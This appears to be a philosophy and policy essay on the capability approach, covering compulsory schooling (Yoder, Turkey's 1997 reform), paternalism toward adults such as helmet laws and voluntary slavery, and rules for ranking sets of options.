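1. A person has a capability only if she can see the functioning as something she is entitled to choose.
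2. Some children grow up believing that they are not entitled to make certain choices, often because of their sex, their sexuality or the religion of their parents.
3. A government can't fairly require parents to teach the opposite of what they believe.
4. So public schools have to teach children that they are entitled to choose.

Ferracioli and Terlazzo's main example is Polly, whose religious community holds that rape cannot occur within marriage. After several births Polly wants to limit her pregnancies, but her husband has sex with her without her consent and she does not protest. The law would protect her, and her community would not threaten her for using it. Ferracioli and Terlazzo say that she nevertheless lacks the capabilities to be free from sexual assault and to make choices about reproduction, because she does not see herself as entitled to refuse.

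Ferracioli and Terlazzo take their account of autonomy from the philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom it requires freedom from coercion, a range of options and the mental capacity to choose among them. As they read Nussbaum, she asks governments to secure the freedom and the options but neglects the mental capacity. She is wary of going further because a state that declares self-directed lives to be better would fail to respect citizens who prefer to live under religious authority. Ferracioli and Terlazzo reply that schools can teach autonomy as a useful tool, since people who have it are less likely to miss out on what they have reason to value. A gay teenager who has learned that he may live openly can still decide not to, out of respect for norms he cares about.

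If "entitled" meant "morally permitted", Ferracioli and Terlazzo's argument would imply that an Amish farmer who thinks it would be wrong for him to vote lacks the capability to vote. Nussbaum's best example of someone who declines an option would then be an example of deprivation. They need a narrower meaning that distinguishes the farmer, who thinks that voting is wrong but that the decision is his, from Polly, who doesn't regard the decision as hers. They probably intend this meaning, because they allow that Polly might hold the same moral beliefs after a better education.

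With that correction, the argument is good, but it is less neutral than Ferracioli and Terlazzo hope. If a community believes that God has given husbands authority over their wives, it will take the lesson as an attack on its religion, however carefully the teacher explains that autonomy is only a tool. Nussbaum says that public-school teachers should not tell pupils that argument is better than faith for solving problems in general. Ferracioli and Terlazzo ask what a teacher should then say to a girl who asks whether forced sex within marriage is rape. The teacher should say that it is, and some parents will object.

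### Two more years for the Amish

*Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a 1972 United States Supreme Court case, is the standard test of how far a state may go in requiring schooling. Wisconsin required children to attend school until at least age 16. According to *The Accommodation Regime*, a textbook chapter on religious freedom, the Old Order Amish wanted to withdraw their children after the eighth grade, at about 14, because they thought the lessons and social life of high school conflicted with their religion. Wisconsin fined Jonas Yoder and other Amish parents, and defended its law as a way to provide economic opportunity and teach civic values.

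The parents won six to one, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. The majority accepted that high school conflicted sharply with the Amish way of life. According to the Federalist Society's summary, the majority also thought that another year or two of school would not produce the benefits Wisconsin claimed.

The Amish did not object to the first eight grades, so the dispute was only about the last two years. Whether a child needs those years depends on which capability is meant. They may add little for a child who will farm among the Amish all her life but a good deal for one who later wants to leave, and at 14 nobody knows which she will be. Schweiger and Graf would ask whether eight grades bring a child up to the threshold, and would also give a 14-year-old more say than a seven-year-old. Ferracioli and Terlazzo's argument favours Wisconsin more strongly,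 because high school would introduce the children to people who live differently, which is a large part of what the parents wanted to avoid.

Nussbaum's principles also tend to support Wisconsin's position. She thinks it "perfectly legitimate" to require secondary as well as primary education, because so many later choices depend on it. Her defence of Amish adults who refuse to vote doesn't apply here, since they are deciding for themselves and Yoder was deciding for his child. Still, in *Creating Capabilities*, she lists a right to homeschooling among the unclear cases that people have to debate in detail, and the dispute over two years of high school could well be another.

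Justice William O. Douglas, who dissented in part, thought that the child, and not only the parents, should have a chance to speak before the state grants an exemption. If parents cut a child's education short, he wrote in a passage quoted in University of South Carolina's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, "his entire life may be stunted and deformed". Douglas sided with the majority about Yoder himself, whose daughter had testified that high school conflicted with her own beliefs.

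Douglas was right to want the children's evidence, but a court can't decide the case on that evidence alone. If Ferracioli and Terlazzo are correct, a girl who says she wants to leave school may say so because she has never thought of staying as something she could choose. A judge who heard her would have to find out whether she understood what high school offered and felt able to disagree with her father.

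### Three more years in Turkey

The justices had to guess what extra schooling would do. Some evidence has since come from Turkey, which raised compulsory schooling from five years to eight in 1997. The number of pupils in those eight grades rose from 9 million to 10.5 million within three years.

The reform had a political motive. Gulesci and Meyersson (2015), in *For the Love of the Republic*, describe how the army forced out an Islamist-led government and then pushed for longer secular schooling to weaken religious conservatism's hold on the young. The main targets were poor families, religious conservatives and Kurds, whose children were the least likely to go on to junior high school.

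Because of the rules on school starting age, the change mainly affected children born after September 1986. Gulesci and Meyersson compared women born shortly before and after that date, who should otherwise have been much alike. This method, a *regression discontinuity design*, avoids comparing girls who stayed in school voluntarily with girls who left, since the two groups may differ in many other ways. The data came from a survey of women who had married, conducted in 2008, when those near the cutoff were about 22.

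The reform added about a year to the average woman's schooling. It raised the share who finished junior high school by 24 percentage points and the share who finished high school, which was still voluntary, by 8 points. Gulesci and Meyersson estimated that each additional year of schooling made women 10 percentage points more likely to have had a say in the decision to marry and 10 points more likely to have a say in using contraception. These are the most encouraging results for capabilities because they measure women's part in making decisions as well as the outcomes.

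The reform delayed marriage less than the differences between more and less educated women would suggest. In a 2013 survey, the median woman with no school qualification had married at 18.9, and the median woman with at least a high-school diploma at 24.6. Kırdar, Dayıoğlu and Koç (2016), in *The Effects of Compulsory Schooling Laws on Teenage Marriage and Births*, studied the reform with the same birth-date method and included women who had never married. The reform cut the probabilities of marriage by age 16 and of a first birth by age 17 by about half. But girls who were still single at 17 became more likely to marry at that age, and after 17 the share who had ever married was the same as it would have been without the reform.

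The same team's earlier draft, *The Effect of Compulsory Schooling Laws on Teenage Marriage and Births* (Kirdar, Dayioglu-Tayfur and Koc, 2011), found that the delay lasted beyond compulsory schooling. That result did not hold when they used the 2013 survey, which gave them a larger sample of women and the exact birth month of each.

Kırdar and colleagues separate two ways in which school could delay marriage. One is an attendance effect, because girls rarely marry while they are in school. The other is a human-capital effect, because education changes their wages, knowledge or preferences. These correspond fairly closely to Nussbaum's two grounds. The first is that school protects a girl of 14 while she is too young to judge a marriage, and the second is that it gives her practice that should be useful later. On the timing of marriage, the Turkish evidence supports the first ground much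 better than the second.

The team later attributed somewhat more of the fall in marriages to education itself. The Economic Research Forum's *Compulsory schooling in Turkey* reports that marriages also fell among girls of 15 and 16, whom the law no longer kept in school, and the researchers see this as a short-lived human-capital effect. That may be right, but more girls were also going on to high school, so some of these girls may have remained unmarried because they were still in school.

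The results for work are weak. Gulesci and Meyersson found small and imprecise effects on women's employment overall. Erten and Keskin, in *For Better or for Worse*, reported better results at work, especially for women from rural areas, but also more psychological violence and financial control by their partners. A later paper, *Does Education Really Cause Domestic Violence* (2021), showed that they had misclassified which women grew up in rural areas, and that correcting the error made the evidence disappear. Using two surveys, it found almost no effect on women's employment, but less physical violence against women who grew up in rural areas.

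Employment is a functioning, so a low employment rate doesn't prove that women lacked the option to work. Some may have preferred to stay at home. But Gulesci and Meyersson describe a labour market that discriminates heavily against women, and three more years of school don't change how employers treat them.

The averages also hide a troubling difference between the daughters of less-educated and better-educated mothers. Women whose mothers had little education stayed in school only until the new minimum. The extra schooling led them to marry earlier, and their husbands were not noticeably better educated, though more of the women did paid work, mostly self-employment. Gulesci and Meyersson suggest that more schooling made these girls more attractive as brides in their own communities, while mixed classes and a ban on headscarves discouraged them from continuing. Daughters of better-educated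 mothers were more likely to finish high school. So the girls the law was most meant to help seem to have gained less from it.

Each additional year of schooling also made women 8 percentage points less likely to wear a headscarf and 7 points less likely to pray regularly. The reform's designers would have counted this as a success. It is unclear whether it widened anyone's options, because a woman may stop wearing a headscarf because she realises she is allowed to, or because her teachers made her ashamed of it. Ferracioli and Terlazzo would welcome the first and should object to the second, but we can't tell from the survey which happened.

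Forced attendance seems to have given Turkish women more say at home and protected many girls from marrying very young, but it did little for their prospects at work. These effects make a reasonable case for compulsory schooling, though a weaker one than the gap between educated and uneducated women would suggest.

### Setting an age limit

Suppose that a programme in a rural district has to decide whether 14-year-olds may leave school. It could work through the following steps:

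1. Name the capability that the extra schooling should produce, and find out how much practice it takes. "Education" is too vague, because a pupil may need five years to read well and ten to qualify as a nurse.
2. Ask whether most children of that age can judge what they would lose by leaving. The answer may differ for school, medical treatment and marriage, so each can have its own age limit.
3. Ask how much of the loss they could make good later. A girl who drops geography can take it up again at twenty, but she can't undo a birth at fifteen.
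4. Listen to the children, and give their reasons more weight as they get older.
5. Make sure that they can comply before punishing anyone for failing to.
6. Check what happens for several years after the requirement ends. Turkish girls could leave school at about 14, but the number who had married caught up only at 17.

A fixed age will be wrong for some children. Testing each child's maturity would be fairer in principle, but it would give officials a lot of discretion, and they might well judge the children of poor or unpopular minorities immature more often than other children. A fixed age with a hearing for exceptions, as Douglas wanted, is probably the better compromise.

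Children should have more of a say than being consulted at the end. Hart and Brando (2018), in *A capability approach to children's well-being, agency and participatory rights in education*, cite the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which entitles children to express views on all matters that affect them, with adult guidance that suits their "evolving capacities". They say adults may overrule a three-year-old who wants to wear summer clothes in the snow, but should be readier to defer to a teenager. They doubt the common assumption that more freedom must leave children worse off, but they also warn against treating children as competent regardless of age.

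Their best point is that children learn to make decisions partly by making them, so the argument for compulsory reading also supports letting pupils decide some things at school. A canteen could offer several healthy lunches, for instance, and let the children choose. A school that decides everything for its pupils until they are 18 has done very little to prepare them for making their own decisions afterwards.

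The fifth step is easy to overlook because a law that compels parents seems to require no spending. In the 2004 PBS interview *Amartya Sen*, Sen said that even in Rajasthan, where few women could read, 80 to 90 per cent of parents wanted their daughters to go to school, and about 80 per cent wanted schooling for girls to be compulsory. He said the obstacles were distant schools and absent teachers. Parents who work in the fields don't know what will happen to a six-year-old if they send her to a school where the only teacher may not turn up. In such places, the government should bind itself to provide nearby schools and teachers who attend before it compels parents to send their children.

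By these steps, the programme should accept a seventeen-year-old's decision to turn down a school place if she could easily take it, can already read well, understands what she is giving up and could come back later. It has a much stronger case for requiring her twelve-year-old sister to attend school.

### Adults who cannot make the choice

A government that overrules a child expects to let her decide eventually, but some adults have cognitive disabilities so severe that they will never be able to judge certain decisions. One might conclude that a government should secure these adults' functionings, such as good food and company, and ignore their capabilities.

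Nussbaum rejects this. She holds that people with cognitive disabilities should have the same capabilities as everyone else, even if a surrogate has to exercise some of them. If someone can't develop enough ability to choose, the surrogate may supply part of the internal capability. Nussbaum's example is voting on behalf of a person who can't make a choice at all. She excludes only people incapable of any active striving, such as those in a permanent vegetative state. Her view rests on the idea that a person's claim to dignity doesn't depend on how well she can reason. Dixon and Nussbaum apply the same idea to children.

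This works well for education. Nussbaum notes that many people with severe cognitive disabilities might be perfectly satisfied without schooling, but that a society fails a child with Down syndrome if it doesn't develop her powers of mind. She needs practice as much as any other child does, and may need more.

Surrogate voting is harder to defend. A woman who can't form a political preference does not become freer because her brother casts a second ballot on her behalf. The best defence is that even though she has no control, like the airline passenger in Sen's example, her vote might still give politicians a reason to look after people like her. That depends on her brother voting for what she needs rather than what he likes, and nobody can check this if the ballot is secret.

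The case for a surrogate is stronger where other people can see the results, as with medical treatment or money. Even there, a surrogate should take over only the decisions that the person can't make even with help, since someone who can't manage a bank account may still know whom she wants to live with. A surrogate also has less justification than a parent for imposing something unpleasant. A parent can say that her daughter will need arithmetic when she grows up, but a surrogate often can't appeal to a later need like this, and so should give more weight to what the person wants now.

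## When the outcome may be required of adults: bodily integrity, health and dignity

Most adults can judge a literacy class or an operation for themselves, and Sen and Nussbaum would generally let them. Yet nearly every government sometimes overrules competent adults. Many require motorcyclists to wear helmets, and courts won't enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. Anyone who wants programmes to aim at capabilities has to decide which of these rules to keep, and why.

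### Protecting a body from its owner

Bodily integrity seems the easiest case for requiring an outcome, because few people think a government should make protection from assault optional. Nussbaum defines it as being able to move freely from place to place, being secure against violent assault, and having opportunities for sexual satisfaction and for choice about reproduction.

People often confuse protecting someone's body from others with overriding that person's own choices about it. When the police arrest a man for beating his wife, they restrain him for her sake. This protects her capabilities, since she can do more afterwards than she could before. When legislators forbid surgeons to amputate a healthy leg at the patient's request, they take an option away from the patient for his own good.

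The duty to prevent assault therefore does not give a government a general licence to stop people from consenting. A law against rape leaves a woman free to have sex with any willing adult. A wife's right to refuse sex with her husband also protects her decision. Nussbaum notes that for many centuries people did not understand that this right was a crucial part of bodily integrity.

Some cases mix overruling a person with protecting her from someone else. When a battered wife asks the police to release her husband, they may refuse because they think she is mistaken about her own interests, in which case they are overruling her. But they may also refuse because they suspect that he threatened her into asking, and then they are still protecting her from him.

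Nussbaum explains her opposition to female genital cutting by contrasting it with celibacy. She has no objection to celibacy, because a celibate woman could have sex and decides against it. Cutting deprives a woman of the opportunity to choose sexual functioning, and so of the opportunity to choose celibacy, much as someone without food can't fast. This argument is decisive against cutting a child, who has not chosen it and will have fewer choices for the rest of her life.

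Suppose an adult asks for an operation that would leave her with fewer options next year. A government that forbids it takes away one of her options today to preserve others for later. The definition of a capability set doesn't settle which options should take priority. The operation's permanence doesn't settle it either, because sterilisation is often permanent too, and Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes choice about reproduction.

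The type of operation also matters. Earp and Johnsdotter (2021), in *Current critiques of the WHO policy on female genital mutilation*, describe how scholars long concentrated on the health risks of the most extreme, mainly African forms, and how people often use the word "mutilation" when the setting or the practitioner is non-Western. Nussbaum's argument fits the extreme forms best. Anyone who wants to ban a less severe operation has to show how much capability it destroys, using the same standard whatever the surgeon's nationality.

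The political theorist Clare Chambers asks why Nussbaum would ban female genital cutting but not breast implants, which women may also choose under the influence of unjust social norms. Chambers wants the state to do more about such influences. Begon (2017), in *Capabilities for All?*, thinks the ban is a mistake and wants the state to do less. She would not permit cutting as people now practise it, by force, on young girls and in unsterile conditions. But she thinks a liberal state should not interfere when an adult voluntarily chooses it.

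Begon seems right about adults who really consent, but a legislature can't assume that they do. Nussbaum observes that women who support cutting may do so amid intimidation and economic and political inequality. If a woman who refuses will lose her family's support, an official can hardly tell consent from submission. A ban might then be defensible as protection against the people pressuring her, which makes it more like arresting the violent husband. Legislators who reason this way should be ready to treat other operations the same way when the pressure and damage are similar.

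### What Nussbaum allowed in 2000 and in 2011

Nussbaum has changed her position on adults more than once. Brune (2018) recounts in *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?* that in 1997 Nussbaum wanted policy to focus only on capabilities, but later made exceptions.

The exceptions for adults are broadest in *Women and Human Development* (2000), where Nussbaum held that some capabilities matter so much that a government may sometimes promote the functioning itself. According to Begon, Nussbaum had in mind health, affiliation, dignity and practical reason. Nussbaum argued that health has value independent of choice, and that a government may reasonably take a stand on it in ways that partly bypass choice. She used this argument to defend health and safety rules and bans on risky activities such as drug use.

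The same book discusses adults who want to permanently give up a major capability, apparently without coercion. Nussbaum thought interference would often be justified in such cases. According to Begon, the practices Nussbaum would prohibit for this reason include voluntary slavery, drug use, suicide and genital cutting.

In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), Nussbaum is far more reluctant to require functionings of adults. She now rejects policies that make adults take up healthy lifestyles, and says that respectful treatment is the one exception to her preference for capabilities. She still expects virtually everyone who uses the approach to prohibit slavery, even by voluntary contract. But she treats selling one's organs, taking hard drugs and playing risky sports as matters of reasonable disagreement. Societies usually compromise on them, and she remarks that the compromises don't always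 make sense, since alcohol is legal and extremely destructive while marijuana was then mostly illegal.

Nussbaum has clearly reversed her position on healthy living. Her position on dangerous activities has changed less than it seems, because she no longer recommends prohibition but doesn't rule it out. She finds reasonable safety regulation plausible unless losing the option, such as boxing without gloves, would make people's lives incompatible with human dignity. Usually it wouldn't, and then her theory leaves the matter to ordinary politics, so a parliament could either ban or permit gloveless boxing and still satisfy her account of justice.

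### Respect for a penny

Nussbaum illustrates the exception for respect with an imaginary policy. The United States government gives every citizen a penny, which they may pay back to buy respectful treatment, and humiliates anyone who keeps it. Nussbaum finds this unacceptable even though everyone can buy respect at a trivial price. Her whole list is based on human dignity, so a government can't treat dignity as optional.

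The exception demands less of citizens than it seems to. Officials have to treat the man respectfully, but he doesn't have to do anything, and he remains free to hold himself in contempt. He loses only the option of giving up respectful treatment in exchange for a penny. The policy is therefore more like draining a malarial swamp than forcing someone into a literacy class.

The exception for dignity would be much larger if it covered private life. Nussbaum's example concerns what a government does to its citizens, so it gives no reason to close the show of a comedian who earns a good living by letting audiences insult him. A ministry that banned the show to protect his dignity would be deciding for him what his dignity requires.

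Slavery is a harder case, because here the law does refuse something an adult says he wants. One defence of this refusal is that a slave gives up nearly every capability at once, including the capability to change his mind. Another, which avoids judging what is good for him, relies on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's argument that a state may decline to enforce a grossly unfair contract because it does not want to help one person exploit another. *Policy without Paternalism* (Begon 2013) draws on Shiffrin's work to test a strictly anti-paternalist theory on voluntary slavery and voluntary amputation.

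The defence based on exploitation has the practical advantage that nobody has to stop a man who wants to obey someone for the rest of his life. The courts only refuse to send him back if he walks out. This protects his capability to leave without requiring him to live in any particular way.

### Five reasons to require a functioning

Claassen thinks Nussbaum's exceptions are consequences of her theory rather than a few loose ends. He derives several categories of functionings promotion from her statements about them, which he regards as more or less unavoidable in a theory of this kind. His article cites nothing by Nussbaum later than 2006, so it doesn't deal with her retreat in *Creating Capabilities*. If he is right that the categories are unavoidable, though, she can't remove them by becoming more reluctant to use them.

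Four of the reasons in the table below explain exceptions that Brune and Begon find in Nussbaum's work. A defender of compulsory voting could add the fifth, participation.

| Category | Reason for requiring the functioning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of voluntary choice | The person can't make the decision voluntarily | Treating a patient whose mental impairment prevents informed consent |
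| Training | People acquire the capability by practising it | Compulsory schooling |
| Support | The functioning keeps the person's other capabilities going | Compulsory safety equipment at work |
| Surrender | The person would permanently give up a major capability | Refusing to recognise a slavery contract |
| Participation | A capability depends on enough people taking part | Compulsory voting |

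Two of Claassen's categories, absence of voluntary choice and surrender, have fairly natural limits, because few adults are unable to make a given decision and few try to give up a major capability forever. But he warns that some of his categories may expand and lead governments to promote functionings widely. The other three, training, support and participation, all look capable of this.

The argument for requiring a functioning as training applies widely, because people learn many things by doing them. Brune's examples include reading, making music, swimming, cycling, keeping up social relationships, programming computers and drafting political programmes. Skills also fade. If a government may make a child practise reading so that she will be able to read, it seems to have a similar reason to make her practise at forty, when she is starting to lose the skill.

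Capabilities depend on each other. Nussbaum herself points out that literacy helps women take part in politics, and that a woman who can look for a job outside the home is better able to protect herself from violence within it. A government that requires healthy living because health supports other capabilities could require paid work for the same reason, and perhaps friendships, since lonely people may neglect their health.

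Many of our options depend on other people taking part. Nobody can play football alone, the capability to take part in local politics is worth little if no one else comes to the meetings, and a village theatre will close without an audience. An official could therefore cite the capabilities of residents who want meetings and plays as a reason to make their neighbours attend.

If governments acted on all these reasons, requiring functionings would no longer be the exception, and the difference between Sen and Nussbaum's view and Arneson's would disappear.

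Brune also argues that someone who allocates resources has to know whether a person has developed a capability to the threshold, and that nobody can tell this without observing the relevant functioning. That is true of many skills, but it justifies much less compulsion than it might seem to. An instructor who wants to know whether a woman can swim may ask her to swim a length, but he has no reason to make her swim every week.

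Training, support and participation give a capability theory some reason to promote nearly any functioning, but that reason may not be strong enough to justify requiring it of adults. Reading practice maintains literacy, for example, but this would justify the state in making adults practise only if many would otherwise lose the ability to read, libraries and free classes wouldn't prevent this, and the ability is worth more than the evenings people would give up. Practical reason, which includes planning one's own life, is also one of Nussbaum's ten capabilities, so officials who compel someone to practise reading restrict one of her capabilities to maintain another.

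### Three checks on the exceptions

According to Claassen, how widely the exceptions will apply also depends on how high the threshold is, how long the list is, and who bears responsibility when people lose capabilities through their own choices.

A low threshold gives officials less reason to intervene. If adequate literacy means being able to read the label on a medicine bottle, most people who have been to school will keep it without help, but if it means being able to follow a parliamentary debate in print, a ministry could judge half the country's adults inadequate. Nussbaum asks for an "ample" threshold, which is generous to people who want help but gives officials more grounds for interfering with people who don't.

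The length of Nussbaum's list matters because each item gives governments further reasons to interfere. She accepts, for example, that someone with opportunities for play may choose to be a workaholic, but she also regards maximum-hours laws as protecting play. A strict limit protects a clerk who would be sacked for going home at six, but it also sends home a colleague who would happily stay until ten. If play weren't on the list, a government would need some other reason to send the colleague home.

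Claassen and Marcus Düwell have criticised Nussbaum's list as too expansive. Begon reports that they would protect only the capabilities essential for agency, a standard they take from the philosopher Alan Gewirth. That would remove some grounds for interference, but probably not the strongest ones, because any list based on agency would include health and basic education, which support nearly all the other capabilities.

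Responsibility is the hardest of the three. Suppose a man wrecks his liver by drinking. If the government owes him treatment however he lost his health, it has a continuing reason to stop him from drinking. If it owes him nothing, it can let him drink, but it can also let him die untreated, and few people would want to call that policy respect for his freedom.

A government could instead let people drink, treat everyone, including those who drink too much, and collect the money to pay for it in advance, for instance through a tax on alcohol. This doesn't restore the man's liver, however, so anyone who cares about his future options as well as the hospital's budget will still be somewhat inclined to interfere.

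### Control over a domain

Begon traces the problem back to Nussbaum's definition of each capability as the opportunity for a particular valuable functioning, so she prefers to speak of control over a domain such as health.

Begon's best argument concerns people who can't perform the functioning at all. Nussbaum's list includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction. A celibate monk has such opportunities and turns them down, but Begon argues that an asexual woman, who feels no sexual desire, can't have them, because sex can't satisfy a desire she lacks. She may still consider her life complete. A government that calls this capability essential to a dignified life implies that her life is not dignified.

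Officials would still insult her if they made the treatment voluntary but justified offering it by saying that she needed it for a life with dignity. Begon calls this "expressive subordination", Nussbaum's phrase for publicly ranking some citizens below others. Officials could more respectfully say that some people want the treatment and that everyone should control this part of their lives.

The change would affect budgets as well as wording. A ministry that wants deaf people to have the capability to hear will pay for cochlear implants, devices that give some deaf people a sense of sound. If it wants them to control their sensory lives, it will also pay for interpreters, visible traffic signals and schools that teach in a medium that suits them. This improves on a list of approved functionings, because a deaf man who doesn't want an implant still gets something he can use.

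Begon's view also removes most of the exceptions for competent adults. If people control their own health, the government can't require healthy living to support their other capabilities. Begon accepts that an adult may have a healthy limb removed, and counts this as an advantage of her theory. She still rules out harm to others. Claassen and Düwell imagined a "Humourless Warrior" who enjoys violence. Begon would let him box or meet willing masochists but would not supply him with victims.

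The idea of control gives less guidance when someone wants to give control up. A man who chooses to lose a leg still controls how he gets about, though he has fewer ways of doing it, whereas a man who becomes a slave controls nothing. Yet Begon says that her approach does not assume people should maintain their autonomy over time. Framing the question in terms of control therefore still leaves a choice between protecting someone's options today and protecting their options next year, and Begon needs a separate argument, such as the one about exploitation, to refuse the slavery contract.

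Begon also moves rather quickly from permission to support. Where Nussbaum won't let people sacrifice their health, Begon argues for policies that help them do what is supposedly unhealthy. A public hospital could allow private surgeons to remove healthy limbs and still refuse to do it itself while patients with cancer are waiting. Refusing for that reason doesn't require anyone to think less of the man who wants the amputation.

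### Whether an offer can be paternalist

Ian Carter thinks that even a government that never compels anyone may be paternalist. His *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?* (2014) examines three accounts of how functionings relate to capabilities and finds some paternalism in each, though in different degrees. He thinks capability theorists move between the accounts because they want to avoid both paternalism and fetishism, which here means valuing a means as though it were an end. To avoid paternalism they emphasise capabilities, but to avoid fetishism they return to functionings, since options seem to matter for what people can do with them.

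Even the least paternalist account, which lets people choose whether to use their capabilities, depends on a list of functionings specified in advance. Carter describes a fourth account that would remove all paternalism by valuing freedom whatever people use it for. In an example Begon discusses, the state would give a disabled man cash to spend as he likes, whereas a capability theorist might offer him an operation to improve his mobility.

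It sounds odd to call the operation paternalist, because the man can turn it down. Begon's definition of paternalism helps to explain the charge, because it includes a motive, distrust of the person's ability to promote his own interests. A ministry shows this distrust if it withholds cash because it thinks disabled people would waste it, but one that pays for mobility because it owes citizens mobility and not violins is making a judgement about its own obligations.

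Carter is right that no theory with a list of capabilities can be neutral about what people do. For someone deciding what to require of adults, though, his complaint is less urgent than Claassen's, because the disabled man can ignore a letter from the hospital but not the police.

### Measures short of compulsion

A government has many options between leaving people alone and fining them. It can publish the risks, change the default, require a waiting period, tax the activity, or regulate sellers without punishing buyers. All of these may push people towards a functioning, so Claassen's question about when to push still applies, but they do less harm than fines if the government answers it wrongly.

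A default changes what happens to people who do nothing. If an employer enrols workers in a health check and lets them cancel with one telephone call, their options are formally the same as if they had to call to enrol, but whether this holds in practice depends on whether they know they can cancel. A tax, by contrast, reduces what people can afford. A steep tax on cigarettes may stop a cleaner from smoking but not a banker, so a programme meant to equalise options should not describe it as a gentle reminder.

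Waiting periods especially suit irreversible decisions. Before an amputation that has no medical purpose, a clinic could require two interviews some months apart and speak to the patient without his family in the room. This is a form of *soft paternalism*, which interferes only to make sure that a choice is informed and voluntary. It protects people who are confused or under pressure, and delays those who have thought about the decision for years by a few months. Soft paternalism is much easier to reconcile with capabilities than a ban, provided that the interviewers are willing to let the patient go ahead.

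Light measures can also fail. A leaflet won't help a factory worker whose employer provides no safety goggles, and he may not dare to complain. Requiring the employer to supply goggles gives the worker an option he lacked, but requiring the worker to wear them removes his option to go without.

### Motorcycle helmets

Suppose a health programme in a country where many motorcyclists suffer head injuries has to decide whether to support a law requiring adult riders to wear helmets. It could begin by checking whether riders can get helmets. If a decent one costs a month's wages, a fine would punish people for being poor, and the programme should bring down the price first. Suppose it has done so, and many riders still don't wear helmets.

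*Absence of voluntary choice* covers some people who ride without helmets. Child passengers don't decide for themselves, and a delivery rider may leave his helmet at home because his employer pays by the trip and complains about delays. Others have never seen good information about the risk. A campaign could inform them and a labour inspector could deal with the employer, but many riders who know the danger would still go without a helmet because they like the wind in their hair.

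*Training* doesn't justify the helmet law, because people learn no skill from wearing a helmet, even for ten years. Training might justify a compulsory riding test.

*Support* gives the best reason for the requirement. A serious brain injury can take away a rider's ability to work, speak, recognise his friends and make plans, which covers most of the capabilities on Nussbaum's list. The requirement is a small burden by comparison, since he can still ride wherever he likes.

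*Surrender* isn't quite the right word for riding without a helmet, because the rider risks his capabilities but doesn't want to give them up. This makes a helmet law less disrespectful. Begon observes that someone who takes drugs at the expense of his health may still value health, and would presumably keep both the drugs and his health if he could. The same is true of nearly every rider without a helmet. The law makes him protect something he already cares about, whereas an Amish farmer who has to vote must act against his convictions.

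*Participation* is a weak justification for requiring helmets, though politicians are likely to use it because other people pay for injured riders' hospital beds. Nobody's capability depends on riders wearing helmets in the way that an election depends on voters. If the worry is money, the state could require riders to insure themselves and let them ride without helmets. Legislators who reject that solution probably care about the riders themselves, and it would be more honest to say so.

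Claassen's checks don't change the result. A severe brain injury leaves the rider below any plausible threshold, and even a very short list would include the capabilities he loses. As for responsibility, a decent hospital will treat him whether or not the accident was his fault, and treatment may not restore what he has lost.

The helmet law is therefore defensible, and *Creating Capabilities* would allow a parliament to pass it, though Begon's theory counts against it for competent adults. Her objection has some force. If preventing brain injuries were reason enough for a law, the parliament should ban motorcycles altogether, since a helmeted rider is still in more danger than a bus passenger. The case for helmets depends on the protection being large compared with the burden on the rider, and a ban on motorcycles or a law requiring daily exercise would burden him far more.

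Requiring helmets also burdens a few riders much more than others. A Sikh who wears a turban as a religious duty can't put a helmet over it, so for him the law comes close to a ban on riding. Britain exempts turbaned Sikhs from its helmet law. The programme should recommend the same exemption, a modest fine for everyone else, and no penalty in districts where the shops have run out of helmets.

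## How to compare two sets of options

Suppose that women in a poor district can do nothing but farm, and the district has money for one programme. It can open a college they could attend, or bring in a quarry that would hire them to break stones, carry stones or load lorries. If the district aims to widen women's capabilities, it has to judge which programme would widen them more.

Two sets of options are easy to compare when one contains everything in the other and more. Few people would say that a woman who can farm or study has less freedom than one who can only farm. But the college would give women the set {farm, study} and the quarry would give them {farm, break, carry, load}, and neither contains the other. Most real choices between programmes are like this. For such cases, economists have proposed valuing a set by its best option, by the number of its options, or by how well it would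 suit the different tastes a person might turn out to have. Foster (2010) reviews these rules in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*.

### The best option

Economists usually value a set by its best element. If *u*(*a*) is the value to a woman of option *a*, the value of a set *A* is

*V*(*A*) = max *u*(*a*), taken over every *a* in *A*.

The obvious argument for this rule is that a woman can take only one option, so she gains nothing from the others. The rule also gives a definite answer for any two sets, and it doesn't reward a programme for adding options that nobody would want. Suppose she values farming at 10, studying at 4 and each of the quarry jobs at 3 or less. Adding the quarry jobs then doesn't make her set of options any better, which seems right.

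But the college does nothing for her either, and if it had already existed, she would have lost nothing when it closed. Sen's complaint that economists overlook the loss of unchosen options applies to this best-element rule. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. By this rule, she is equally well placed whether her society allows her no other career or lets her choose engineering from dozens.

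Foster identifies an assumption behind this result. Suppose one set offers at least as much freedom as a second set, and at least as much as a third. The best-element rule then implies that the first set offers at least as much freedom as the second and third combined. This is reasonable if we care only about the best option, but not if variety matters, because two sets that are each too narrow may together offer a good range.

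### Counting the options

The simplest way to give unchosen options some weight is to count them. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three axioms has to do this:

1. *No choice.* Any two sets with one option each offer equal freedom.
2. *Some choice.* A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
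3. *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing an option they share, doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They also assume that the ranking is consistent, so that if *A* offers at least as much freedom as *B*, and *B* as much as *C*, then *A* offers at least as much as *C*. The only ranking that satisfies all of this is

*A* offers at least as much freedom as *B* if and only if |*A*| ≥ |*B*|,

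where |*A*| is the number of options in *A*.

To see why, take any four jobs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. By the no-choice axiom, {*a*} and {*c*} rank equally. By independence, adding *b* to both leaves them equal, so {*a*, *b*} ranks equally with {*b*, *c*}. Since {*b*} and {*d*} also rank equally, adding *c* to both shows that {*b*, *c*} ranks equally with {*c*, *d*}. So {*a*, *b*} ranks equally with {*c*, *d*}, and similar steps show that any two sets of the same size rank equally. The some-choice axiom ranks {*a*, *b*} above {*a*}. Adding *c* to both puts {*a*, *b*, *c*} above {*a*, *c*}, and therefore above every other set of two. Repeating these steps for larger sets shows that a larger set always ranks above a smaller one.

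Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this rule naive. Foster reports that Sen replied by comparing a set of three options that are great, terrific and wonderful with a set of three that are bad, awful and dismal. Under the rule, both sets offer equal freedom. In the district, the quarry ranks higher by four options to two, and its lead would grow if the owner split loading into day and night loading.

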